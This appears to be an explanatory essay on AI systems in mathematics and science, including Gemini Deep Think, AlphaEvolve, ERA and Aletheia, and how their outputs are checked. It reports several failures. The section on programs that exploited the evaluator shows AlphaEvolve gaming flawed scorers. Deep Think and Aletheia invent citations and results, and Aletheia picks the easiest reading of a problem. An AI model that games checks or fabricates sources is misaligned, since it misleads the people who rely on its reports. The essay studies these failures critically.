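Epoch AI therefore also gave Deep Think two harder problems from the 2024 Olympiad, ten times each, and it never solved either. In the first, a snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Each time the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top, but it remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee the snail reaches the bottom. A clever strategy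 needs at most three, whereas trying one column after another could take 2,023.

In four of its ten tries, Deep Think gave the correct answer, three, with a completely wrong proof. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and then argued that a successful third attempt must exist, without describing it. This plan can fail if the monsters lie along a diagonal. A program that checked only the final number would have marked all four tries as correct.

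The second problem concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of rational numbers, and asks for the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take. The answer is two. In nine of its ten tries, Deep Think answered one, often inventing references to support false intermediate claims. In the other try, it found an example with two values, but then made up a result similar to the one it needed to rule out a third value. Both problems were public before the model's knowledge cut-off, so it may even have seen solutions in training.

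AlphaProof, an older, specialised system, had solved this second problem in 2024, while the public version of the newer and much broader model could not. Epoch AI found AlphaProof's proof uninspiring, a low-level case-by-case analysis, but Lean had verified it. AlphaProof did have the advantage of up to three days and further training during the contest.

Two professional mathematicians also tried Deep Think for Epoch AI, and both found it helpful. Dan Romik asked it to find errors in a graduate textbook he had written. Many of the errors it reported were spurious, but it caught a real logical error in the commentary on a proof. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight problems from his research. For six of them, it cited works that did not exist or did not contain the results it attributed to them, and he concluded that users would have to check every reference by hand.

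Deep Think could also get children's arithmetic wrong. Asked how many trucks were needed to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each, with a limit of 2,000 pounds per truck, it answered three. The flagstones weigh 6,000 pounds in total, which is three times the limit, but each truck can carry only 26 whole flagstones, so the job needs four trucks. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says that systems able to solve Olympiad problems can still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone rephrases the question slightly.

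### The loss of the machine check

When AlphaProof failed on a problem, its user knew because Lean had not accepted a proof. Deep Think can produce several pages of readable, confidently written mathematics with an error in the middle, and someone competent has to read the whole proof to find it. The Olympiad provides such readers, but a user of the Gemini app may not have one.

Hassabis's description of Deep Think would avoid this problem. He told Manyika that the gold-medal model converts each question into a formal language and works on a proof until it is verifiably correct. But Luong and Lockhart say that the model worked in ordinary language from start to finish, and they present this as the main advance over 2024. Their account is more reliable because they led the project and described the method in detail at the time. Hassabis's description fits AlphaProof well, and the endnote to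 his remark cites the AlphaProof paper, so he or his editors probably mixed up the two systems.

A developer can partly replace Lean by having language models check one another's proofs. NVIDIA took this approach at the 2026 Olympiad, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The system began each problem with 384 attempts at a proof. Two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model each judged every attempt eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if they judged it complete and correct all sixteen times. Otherwise, it used the criticisms to revise the best attempts and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

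The official graders gave NVIDIA's proofs 30 points, just enough for gold. The system's own checkers and a separate jury of models that later marked the work both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models probably share a blind spot. The error was small and the checkers were clearly useful, but a shared blind spot is hard to remove by adding more checks by similar models. Lean avoids this weakness because it applies rules of logic instead of judging whether an argument looks convincing.

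Ordinary language and formal checking can also work together. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasons informally and then has to produce a proof that Lean accepts. For the 2026 Olympiad problems, its developers added a final judge that compares the Lean proof with the original problem and the informal solution, and rejects the proof if they do not match. This addresses the risk that Lean has verified the wrong statement, although the comparison is itself a matter of judgment. DeepMind has also continued to develop its formal systems, and Luong and Lockhart expect future tools to combine the two approaches. The general model used in 2025 had no machine check, but this was a design choice, and a later system could restore it.

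### The 2026 Olympiad

VentureBeat reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned to return in 2026 "in search of a perfect score". No Google score for 2026 is known, though the company may have taken part without publishing one. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored the maximum of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), drawing on Agence France-Presse, adds that Huawei announced the same score. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and according to RedNote the rules prohibited human help during the test. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores.

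Deep Think's 35 points therefore show what a leading general model could do in July 2025, and the model has improved since. By February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had reported that it scored up to 90% on a set of advanced Olympiad-style proof problems when given enough computation. The weaknesses that Epoch AI found in the public version also belong to that earlier period and may not apply to later versions.

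Results on the 2026 problems also show how much a score can depend on the scaffold, the ordinary software that prompts a model and manages its attempts. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares several models in their developers' own coding agents with the same models in a different scaffold, called AutoFyn. In these unofficial runs, other AI models audited the proofs and three former medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, completed all six problems in both scaffolds. A weaker model, GLM 5.2, scored 20.7 points in the coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. A general model's score in one scaffold can therefore considerably understate what other users could get from it.

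## Checking by program: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve takes only problems whose solutions a program can mark, unlike Deep Think's Olympiad proofs, which human graders had to read. Gemini suggests changes to a piece of code, an evaluator runs the changed code and scores it, and Gemini then suggests further changes to the versions that scored well. Most of Gemini's suggestions can be useless without harming the final result, as long as the evaluator is sound. If the Checking premise holds for any system built on a general model, it should hold for AlphaEvolve.

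### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve's users define the problem and leave the method to the system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The user first writes the evaluator, which runs a candidate program, checks the resulting drawing for forbidden shapes, and returns the number of lines as the score. The user also supplies a starting program and marks the parts that Gemini may change. This program has to run, but it can be as crude as one that draws no lines.

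Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the rest of the loop is automatic. AlphaEvolve assembles a prompt from the program being improved, some earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user has added, such as equations or a research paper. Gemini replies with an edit that lists the exact lines to remove and the new lines to replace them. In the 2025 version, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many edits, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones.

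AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program. Scoring may take seconds or around 100 hours of computing spread over many machines. To avoid running long tests on a broken program, the user can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, so that a candidate advances only if it did well in the earlier stages. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. That part of the score comes from a model, so it is not an independent check.

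A database stores the programs with their scores. It keeps a varied set rather than only the best program, because the search could otherwise easily get stuck on a good program that every small change makes worse, even though a very different one would do better. Its design borrows from two older methods, one that sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each, and another that maintains several separate populations that develop in different directions. The next prompt draws on this set. The process changes only the collection of programs, not Gemini itself.

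For many problems, users ask AlphaEvolve for a program that searches for an answer rather than one that outputs it directly. A call to Gemini is slow, but a search program written by Gemini can try millions of candidates in its allotted time, perhaps 100 or 1,000 seconds. Each new search program starts from the best answer so far, and its score depends on how much it improves that answer.

Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments and concentrated on mathematics, computer science and the engineering of computer systems. A program can count the lines in a drawing, but finding out whether a compound shrinks a tumour takes an experiment. This restriction made AlphaEvolve's outputs easy to check but ruled out most of laboratory science.

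### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the matrix problem from the earlier example of Gemini behind a one-number interface. The problem is to multiply two four-by-four matrices, which takes 64 multiplications with the textbook method. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method adds some entries together before multiplying, so that one of the seven products is (a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>22</sub>)(b<sub>11</sub> + b<sub>22</sub>). Sums and differences of the seven products then give the four entries of the answer. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, so the method can be used on the blocks and then again for each of the seven block products, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

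For 56 years, nobody found a scheme of this kind that needed fewer than 49 multiplications and worked outside special number systems. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which can include multiples of the square root of −1.

Gemini rewrote a program that searched for the scheme, rather than writing the scheme itself. The starting program was a standard optimiser, which begins with random weights for the sums and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. Over 15 successive edits, Gemini added, among other changes, random noise to make the optimiser explore more widely and a penalty that pushed the weights towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it got there.

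An optimiser tends to end with weights like 0.4999998, which give almost the right product, so the evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number. Anyone can check the rounded scheme exactly by multiplying out the brackets and comparing the result with the textbook formula. If the two agree, the scheme is correct for all matrices.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for larger matrices. A 16-by-16 matrix is a four-by-four arrangement of four-by-four blocks. The new scheme multiplies two such matrices with 48 block products, each taking 48 multiplications of numbers, for a total of 2,304, while Strassen's method takes 49 × 49 = 2,401. Each time the width of the matrix grows by a factor of four, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48 instead of 49. For width n, it therefore grows roughly as n<sup>2.792</sup> (the exponent is log 48 / log 4) instead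 of n<sup>2.807</sup>. With ten levels of blocks, when the matrices are about a million entries wide, the saving reaches 19%.

This calculation works only if the scheme remains valid when its entries are blocks. Some older schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications don't work for blocks because they rely on xy being equal to yx, as it is for numbers. One trick, due to Shmuel Winograd, computes x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> by multiplying (x<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>) by (x<sub>2</sub> + y<sub>1</sub>) and subtracting x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>1</sub>y<sub>2</sub>. The subtracted products can be reused across a whole row or column, which also brings the total for four-by-four matrices down to 48. But the multiplication produces y<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> where the answer needs x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub>. These are equal for numbers but usually not for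 matrices, so the trick gives wrong answers when applied to blocks.

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reduced the count to 47 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0 and two copies of an unwanted term therefore cancel out. The scheme fails in ordinary arithmetic because the two copies add up to twice the term. AlphaTensor was a narrow model that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning to find matrix multiplication schemes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents the new result as a significant advance over this specialised predecessor. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes, for example from 66 to 63 for multiplying a three-by-four matrix by a four-by-seven one. It only matched the record of 93 for two five-by-five matrices.

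The comparison suggests that a general model can outperform a narrow one at the task the narrow one was built for, though it was not a controlled test. AlphaEvolve came later, and Gemini could draw on published work about optimisation that AlphaTensor was not trained on.

The 48-multiplication scheme is also less useful in practice than the attention it received suggests. It uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three real multiplications, so the scheme saves nothing on a single pair of small matrices with real entries. The count ignores additions and the time a computer spends moving data. Mathematicians know methods with exponents below 2.4, but these would save time only on matrices too large for any computer.

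### Results on open problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched answers were probably already the best possible.

The improvements varied in size. AlphaEvolve packed twelve hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger hexagon with sides of length 3.942, down from the previous record of 4. On a problem set by Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It also found a way for 593 spheres in eleven-dimensional space to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The true maximum could be as high as 868.

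Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and two colleagues then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. Preparing a problem took a few hours on average, much less than they would expect for a conventional computer search. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on several. They found it good at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had yet had time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that require a deep new insight.

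AlphaEvolve's performance also depended on its user, and it always did much better with an expert in the subject. In one problem, the task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every second term, every third term, or terms at any other fixed spacing stays between −2 and 2. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. When the researchers suggested a sequence in which the sign at position 15, for instance, is the product of the signs at positions 3 and 5, it reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. These results came from mathematicians working with a general model and an evaluator, so they are weaker evidence of what AlphaEvolve would find alone.

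One of the 67 was the sixth problem of the 2025 Olympiad, which Deep Think had failed to solve. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement of the tiles in that problem. But the Olympiad asks for the smallest possible number of tiles, together with a proof. An arrangement proves that its number of tiles is enough, but not that fewer would fail, which is usually harder to prove. AlphaEvolve searches for examples, so for most problems it can improve only one of the two bounds. It also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures and found none, which left those conjectures unresolved.

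Other researchers have since beaten some of AlphaEvolve's records. One problem concerns how much larger the set of differences between two groups of whole numbers can be than the set of their sums. AlphaEvolve raised a related bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians soon reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the older ones. On another problem, two researchers slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's first result of 0.8962. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961.

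### Programs that exploited the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues report that in several experiments, AlphaEvolve produced programs that scored well because of a flaw in the set-up and did not solve the problem. They call this a "cheating phenomenon", but it requires no intention to deceive, because the loop builds on whatever scores well, including flawed solutions.

The clearest case was the first problem they attempted, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. Overlaps and areas are integrals, which a computer usually estimates by evaluating the function at many separate points. This works well for smooth functions but can fail badly for a function that is high at the chosen points and low between them, because the computer then greatly overestimates the integral. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and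 it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

The researchers could tell the score was impossible because mathematicians had proved that no function can exceed 0.411 on this problem. Many open problems have no proven limit that close to the best known answer, so a moderately inflated score on one of them could have been mistaken for a discovery.

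With hindsight, the researchers would have allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed series of intervals. A computer can calculate the relevant integrals of such a function exactly, so there is no estimate to exploit. They took this approach in related problems and improved every record they tried to beat.

An evaluator can also fail when it has to confirm that something holds everywhere but tests only selected points. A function may be positive at every point on a grid and still dip below zero between two of them. Georgiev and colleagues call an evaluator with such gaps "leaky". For one problem, they compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. A fast evaluator lets the search try more candidates but has more errors for the search to find. A sensible compromise is to search with the fast one and recheck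 the best results with the exact one. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar for a problem about polynomials, measuring candidates at a few points during the search and at more afterwards. They also saw programs take advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

An accurate evaluator can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. In one experiment, the researchers looked for sets of N numbers with few different sums and few different products, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. In the best general construction, the larger of the two counts is about N<sup>3/2</sup>. For primes of around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The counts were right, but the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would disappear as N grew, so the scores at those sizes were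 weak evidence about larger sets.

A surprising score can also be correct. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed was the complete answer. When they examined its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots add up to zero. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved the two inequalities in the corrected version.

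Experts found all of these cases by looking closely at the results. Tao and his co-authors knew what a plausible answer looked like, and the objects they studied were harmless. A company that uses AlphaEvolve to make its software faster may have neither advantage. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the evaluator needs careful design.

### What a good score settles

A score guarantees only that one evaluator gave one candidate a certain number. How much we can conclude from it depends on how closely the evaluator matches the question, as four of the mathematical results show.

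| Problem | What the evaluator established | What remained to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four-by-four complex matrices | The scheme with 48 multiplications is exactly correct | Whether fewer would be enough |
| Touching spheres in eleven dimensions | 593 spheres fit, apart from overlaps of less than about 10<sup>−20</sup> | Whether a slight adjustment removes the overlaps, which a short mathematical argument proves |
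| Points spread evenly over a sphere | The error in the evenness condition is below 10<sup>−8</sup> | Whether an exact arrangement exists nearby, which the researchers left for later work |
| Kakeya sets in three dimensions | The sets are small for the primes tested | Whether this is true for all suitable primes |

Kakeya sets contain a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small they can be. In this version of the problem, the coordinates are remainders after division by a prime. Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, but an evaluator can test only finitely many. They gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, which derived a proof and a formula for the size of the sets. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof then translated one of the proofs into Lean, which confirmed it.

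In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and Deep Think's estimate was not an exact formula that the researchers could compare with computed sizes, so they had to check the proof by hand. In three dimensions, the same three Google systems had produced a machine-checked theorem.

Checking therefore holds fully for the matrix scheme but only partly for most of the other results. Programs can also contain harmful extra code, as in the one-number example. The evaluator has to run a program to score it, so code written by Gemini runs before anyone has inspected it. Limited action therefore depends on whether the operator runs the evaluator in isolation.

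### ERA and scores based on data

Most scientific software has no exact test like the one for matrices, so its developers measure how well it predicts or describes data. A program that does well on old data may still do badly on new data. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) extends the method to such software. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues explain how ERA works and test it in several sciences.

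As in AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them, in this case inside a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running untrusted code. ERA arranges all the programs in a tree, with each new program attached to the one it came from. To decide which program to rewrite next, it adds the program's rank to a bonus of

√N / (n × (1 + v)),

where n is the number of programs in the tree, v is one plus the number of programs descended from this one, and N is the sum of v over the whole tree. A program with few descendants gets a larger bonus. The search therefore concentrates on high-scoring programs, but it can return to any earlier one when a promising line stops improving. Users can add research ideas to the prompt, such as a summary of a published method or a proposal to combine two methods.

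One test used measurements of gene activity in single cells. Data from different laboratories differ for technical reasons, such as equipment, as well as for biological ones. Biologists already have nearly 300 software tools for removing the technical differences while preserving the biological ones. Of 87 methods that ERA implemented, 40 scored higher than every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% above the best published method, partly because it used the output of one existing technique as the input to another.

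Aygün and colleagues guarded against misleading scores by having ERA improve its programs on one dataset and using a leaderboard that tested them on six others, with 1.7 million cells in total. A program that had only adapted to quirks of the first dataset should have done poorly on the rest. This precaution does not help if the quality measures are flawed, since a program could exploit the same flaw in every dataset. Experts also read the code and confirmed that nearly all the programs followed the methods ERA had been asked to implement.

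The forecasting results are impressive but harder to interpret. During the 2024–25 season, research teams sent weekly forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions to a hub coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combined them into a single forecast. ERA's model, tested afterwards on the same season, had an average error of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's combined forecast, on a measure that also penalises forecasts for being too confident or too vague. ERA chose its model for each period based on performance over the preceding six weeks, not the weeks being predicted.

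This was still a retrospective test. The study used data available on 1 May 2025, whereas the teams had forecast each week with the figures they had at the time, which health authorities may later have corrected. That could have given ERA an advantage. Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the combined forecast, but this is weaker evidence than the full-season result because they compared the strategies over only three weekly forecasting dates.

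Unlike a matrix scheme, a forecast also can be checked only after the weeks it describes have passed, and by then a hospital may already have acted on it. A good record is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but a new variant could make that record irrelevant. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive software from making scientific discoveries, which requires reasoning about causes and theories.

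### The program that leaves the system

The results that people end up using often contain no language model. Google's scheduling rule is the best example. A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no more jobs fit and those processors go to waste. Google wanted a rule that would leave fewer machines in this condition.

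The rule that AlphaEvolve found fits in one line. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, the job would take half of each, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, it would take half of the processors and an eighth of the memory, so the score is −4.875. Borg therefore prefers the first machine, since the second would be left with 56 gigabytes of memory but only 2 processors. Between two equally balanced machines, the rule gives a higher score to the one with more free capacity.

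AlphaEvolve's evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and introduced it in all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be wasted. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year.

The rule runs constantly, and nobody reviews each placement. But Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the rule only ranks those, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine that Borg had excluded. Novikov and colleagues explain that Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and correct the resulting code and predict what it will do. A neural network that made the same choices would have been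 much harder to inspect.

This rule is narrower than AlphaFold by almost any standard. It satisfies Limited ability because it is a formula with two inputs that can only rank machines. Someone who stole it would learn a little about scheduling and gain no access to Gemini. A general model can evidently produce a tool with none of the model's breadth.

The products are sometimes more complex. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses in which the system improved existing neural networks. One, DeepConsensus, corrects errors in DNA sequencing. The improved version led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and PacBio, which makes sequencing instruments, is benefiting from it. Another network helps plan how much each power plant on a grid should produce to meet demand without overloading any line. AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which this network found a plan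 that satisfied all the constraints from 14% to over 88%.

These figures come from the developer, Google DeepMind, which does not claim that the second network runs a working grid. An operator would need another method for the remaining cases, which could be almost 12% of the total. A program can use the grid's equations to check whether a plan breaks a limit before anyone carries it out. Both networks are still narrow, since one only corrects DNA sequences and the other only proposes plans for grids. But engineers cannot read them as they can read the scheduling rule, so they must rely more on testing.

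AlphaEvolve remains general, whatever it produces. Google DeepMind describes it as suitable for any problem whose solution can be expressed as an algorithm and verified automatically, and now offers it to businesses through Google Cloud. The user who writes the evaluator decides what the search will improve, so a user with a harmful aim could write one that rewards harmful programs. The same is true of ERA, which also works with general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Aygün and colleagues warn that such systems reduce the expertise people need for sophisticated computational work, including in dangerous fields. Someone who has only the scheduling rule cannot use it for such work. For someone with access to AlphaEvolve or ERA, the obstacles are Gemini's refusals and any limits the operator places on the evaluators users may submit.

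## Checking by mathematicians: Deep Think on research problems

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can throw out thousands of bad programs before anyone looks at the results. A proof in ordinary language has no such filter, so someone who knows the subject has to read it, check that each step follows, and decide how much detail a step needs. Competent readers do not always agree. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how five mathematicians marked a proof by a Gemini-based system. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step appealed only to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after debating the point.

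Olympiad organisers word their problems carefully and already have a solution, but a research problem may be badly stated, an earlier paper may already contain the answer, or the answer may be of little interest. Anyone checking a research proof has to consider these possibilities as well as the logic.

Google DeepMind turned to research problems after the 2025 Olympiad. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) presented the results on 11 February in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. Experts worked with Deep Think on 18 problems in computer science, physics and economics, directing it closely. One technique was to ask for a proof or a refutation in the same prompt, so that the model would not simply argue for whatever the question seemed to assume.

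Some of these results are much easier to check than others. A 2015 paper on data streams contained the conjecture that copying an arriving item is always worth less than moving the original. Deep Think found a counterexample with three items, which a reader can confirm by working out the values. For the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings (hypothetical thread-like defects in space), it replaced an infinite series with a finite formula, and a computer can compare the two numerically. For two network problems, however, it used theorems from distant branches of mathematics, so a referee needs to know both fields. By February, one of the 18 results had been through review at a major conference, and most of the others were still on their way to conferences or journals.

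### How Aletheia writes a proof

Google DeepMind built an agent for pure mathematics on top of Deep Think and codenamed it Aletheia, after the Greek goddess of truth. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains how it was meant to handle the long arguments and large literature of research mathematics. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier checks it for mistakes. If the verifier finds none, Aletheia returns the solution. If it finds small ones, a reviser corrects them and the verifier checks the new version. If it finds a fatal flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia can search the web for relevant papers. It can also report that it has no solution, so that mathematicians don't have to read a bad one.

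All of this happens in ordinary language, so the verifier is also a language model and may miss the same errors as the generator, as NVIDIA's checkers did at the Olympiad.

The loop seems to help. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think alone 13 problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, with the same base model and about twice the computation. Deep Think solved eight. This comparison favours Aletheia, because the problems came from its own successes and Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed. A fairer comparison uses Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, on which Luong and Mirrokni report scores of about 46% for Aletheia and at most about 38% for Deep Think.

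Some errors get past the verifier. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia tends to invent results, or misstate what real papers prove, to complete an argument. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten research questions from their own work. Aletheia produced two answers to the seventh, one valid and one not. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that the fatal error in the invalid proof is so well hidden that GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, has difficulty refuting it precisely. Before testing their own checking agent on this proof, the researchers cut the text down to the part with the error and spelled out an assumption that specialists take for granted. A user who did not already know where the error was could not have given the agent this help.

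### Grading autonomy and significance

Few people can tell whether a new theorem is important, so it is easy to exaggerate what an AI system has achieved. Feng and colleagues note that developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and that mathematicians now have one too, because a result attracts more attention if an AI helped find it. They propose grading each result on two scales.

The scale for autonomy has three levels. At level H, people did the main work and the AI's part was minor. At level C, both made essential contributions. At level A, the AI produced the core mathematics, although people may have posed the question and written the paper. Significance runs from 0, for something suitable as a student exercise, through 1, for a new result too slight for a research paper, to 2, for work that a reputable journal would publish. Level 3 is for major advances, of the sort that appear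 in the top five general journals, and level 4 for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Google's own results received these grades:

| Result | Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 | A | 0 |
| Erdős problem 1051 | A | 1 |
| Eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry | A | 2 |
| Bounds on systems of interacting particles | C | 2 |
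| A generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | C | 2 |
| Contributions to two further papers | H | 2 |

The eigenweights paper is the strongest case of autonomy. A mathematician asked for the constants for one family of groups and then for two more, and Aletheia answered correctly each time. Deep Think alone failed on all three prompts. In the work on interacting particles, Aletheia proposed a strategy and several key lemmas, and the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo turned these into a rigorous proof, replacing some of the arguments with simpler ones of their own. They had to understand every step to write the proof, so they did most of the checking as part of the research.

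Google claimed nothing at level 3 or 4. Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to extremely influential ones. Several of the level 2 papers came from lucky successes in a larger testing effort, in which Aletheia made no progress by itself on most problems. The grades are therefore weak evidence of how often a mathematician who brings Aletheia a new problem would get anything useful.

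### The Erdős problems

The Erdős study gives a better idea of the success rate because it counts the failures. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions and conjectures, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has been collecting on a website since 2023. The site marks a problem as open if nobody has found a published solution, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which OpenAI's model found solutions that the site had missed.

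In early December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly screened the answers and kept 27 for closer study. Specialists then examined these and consulted outside experts.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia put forward as possibly correct | 212 |
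| Answers that the mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Correct answers not found in the existing literature | 4 |

Aletheia withheld an answer to 488 problems, which saved the team a lot of reading but may have discarded some correct solutions. The mathematicians could mark 200 of the answers that the verifier accepted, and 137 of those were fundamentally flawed.

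Another 50 answers were valid but did not address the intended problem. Some mathematical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and Aletheia had not received the website's definitions. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out, which made the problem too easy. In the Aletheia paper, Feng and colleagues add that the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that it was not the intended one. AlphaEvolve's search similarly exploited gaps in its evaluators.

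Nine of the remaining 13 answers were already in the literature. For five problems, Aletheia found and cited the published solution. It seems to have solved the other four independently, but it may have absorbed the ideas in training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". One of these solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently did not know they had answered Erdős. Another problem was a variant of one from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The search for such precedents took longer than any other step and reduced the number of apparently new results from nine to four.

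Of the four remaining results, two answer only part of a longer problem, and the experts thought that none would make a research paper by itself. The most interesting is Problem 1051, about whether certain rapidly converging series always have irrational sums. The right specialist could probably have settled the other three easily. Aletheia mainly found problems that had stayed open because few people had looked at them, which is still useful when experts are short of time. Google has improved the underlying model since December 2025, so a newer version might do better.

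### How much of the checking time produced something new

Feng and colleagues count answers, not hours, so the share of checking time that led to a new result is a matter of estimation. Suppose that screening takes one hour for each of the 212 answers, and that closer study takes a further k hours for each of the 27 that survive. The share of the total spent on the four new results is then

4(1 + k) / (212 + 27k).

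If closer study took no extra time, the mathematicians would have spent 4/212 of their time, or about 2%, on answers that contained something new. If it took ten hours per answer, the share would be 44/482, or about 9%. However long it took, the share would stay below 4/27, or about 15%. On these assumptions, at least 85% of their time went on answers that contained nothing new.

The estimate assumes that all answers at the same stage were equally demanding, which is surely untrue. The rest of the time was not entirely wasted, because nine problems now have a known solution and dozens of others need better wording. But anyone who claims that AI speeds up mathematics should subtract this time from the time saved. Feng and colleagues complain that such claims usually rest on the successes alone.

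### The AI co-mathematician

Aletheia works by itself and returns a finished answer. In May, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's system of the same name, which involves the mathematician throughout. The system uses standard Gemini models without special training, so it is a scaffold around a general model.

The user discusses the problem with a coordinating agent until they agree on the question and a list of goals. The coordinator then opens a separate workstream for each goal, such as searching the literature, writing a program or attempting a proof. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents, including Deep Think. The user can step in at any time.

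Fixed rules make it harder for the agents to declare success too early. An agent cannot mark its code as finished until the code passes its tests and a reviewing agent accepts both the code and the tests. A written report needs the approval of every reviewing agent; without it, the user sees the report with a prominent warning. Margin notes show where each claim came from, and the system keeps a record of failed attempts.

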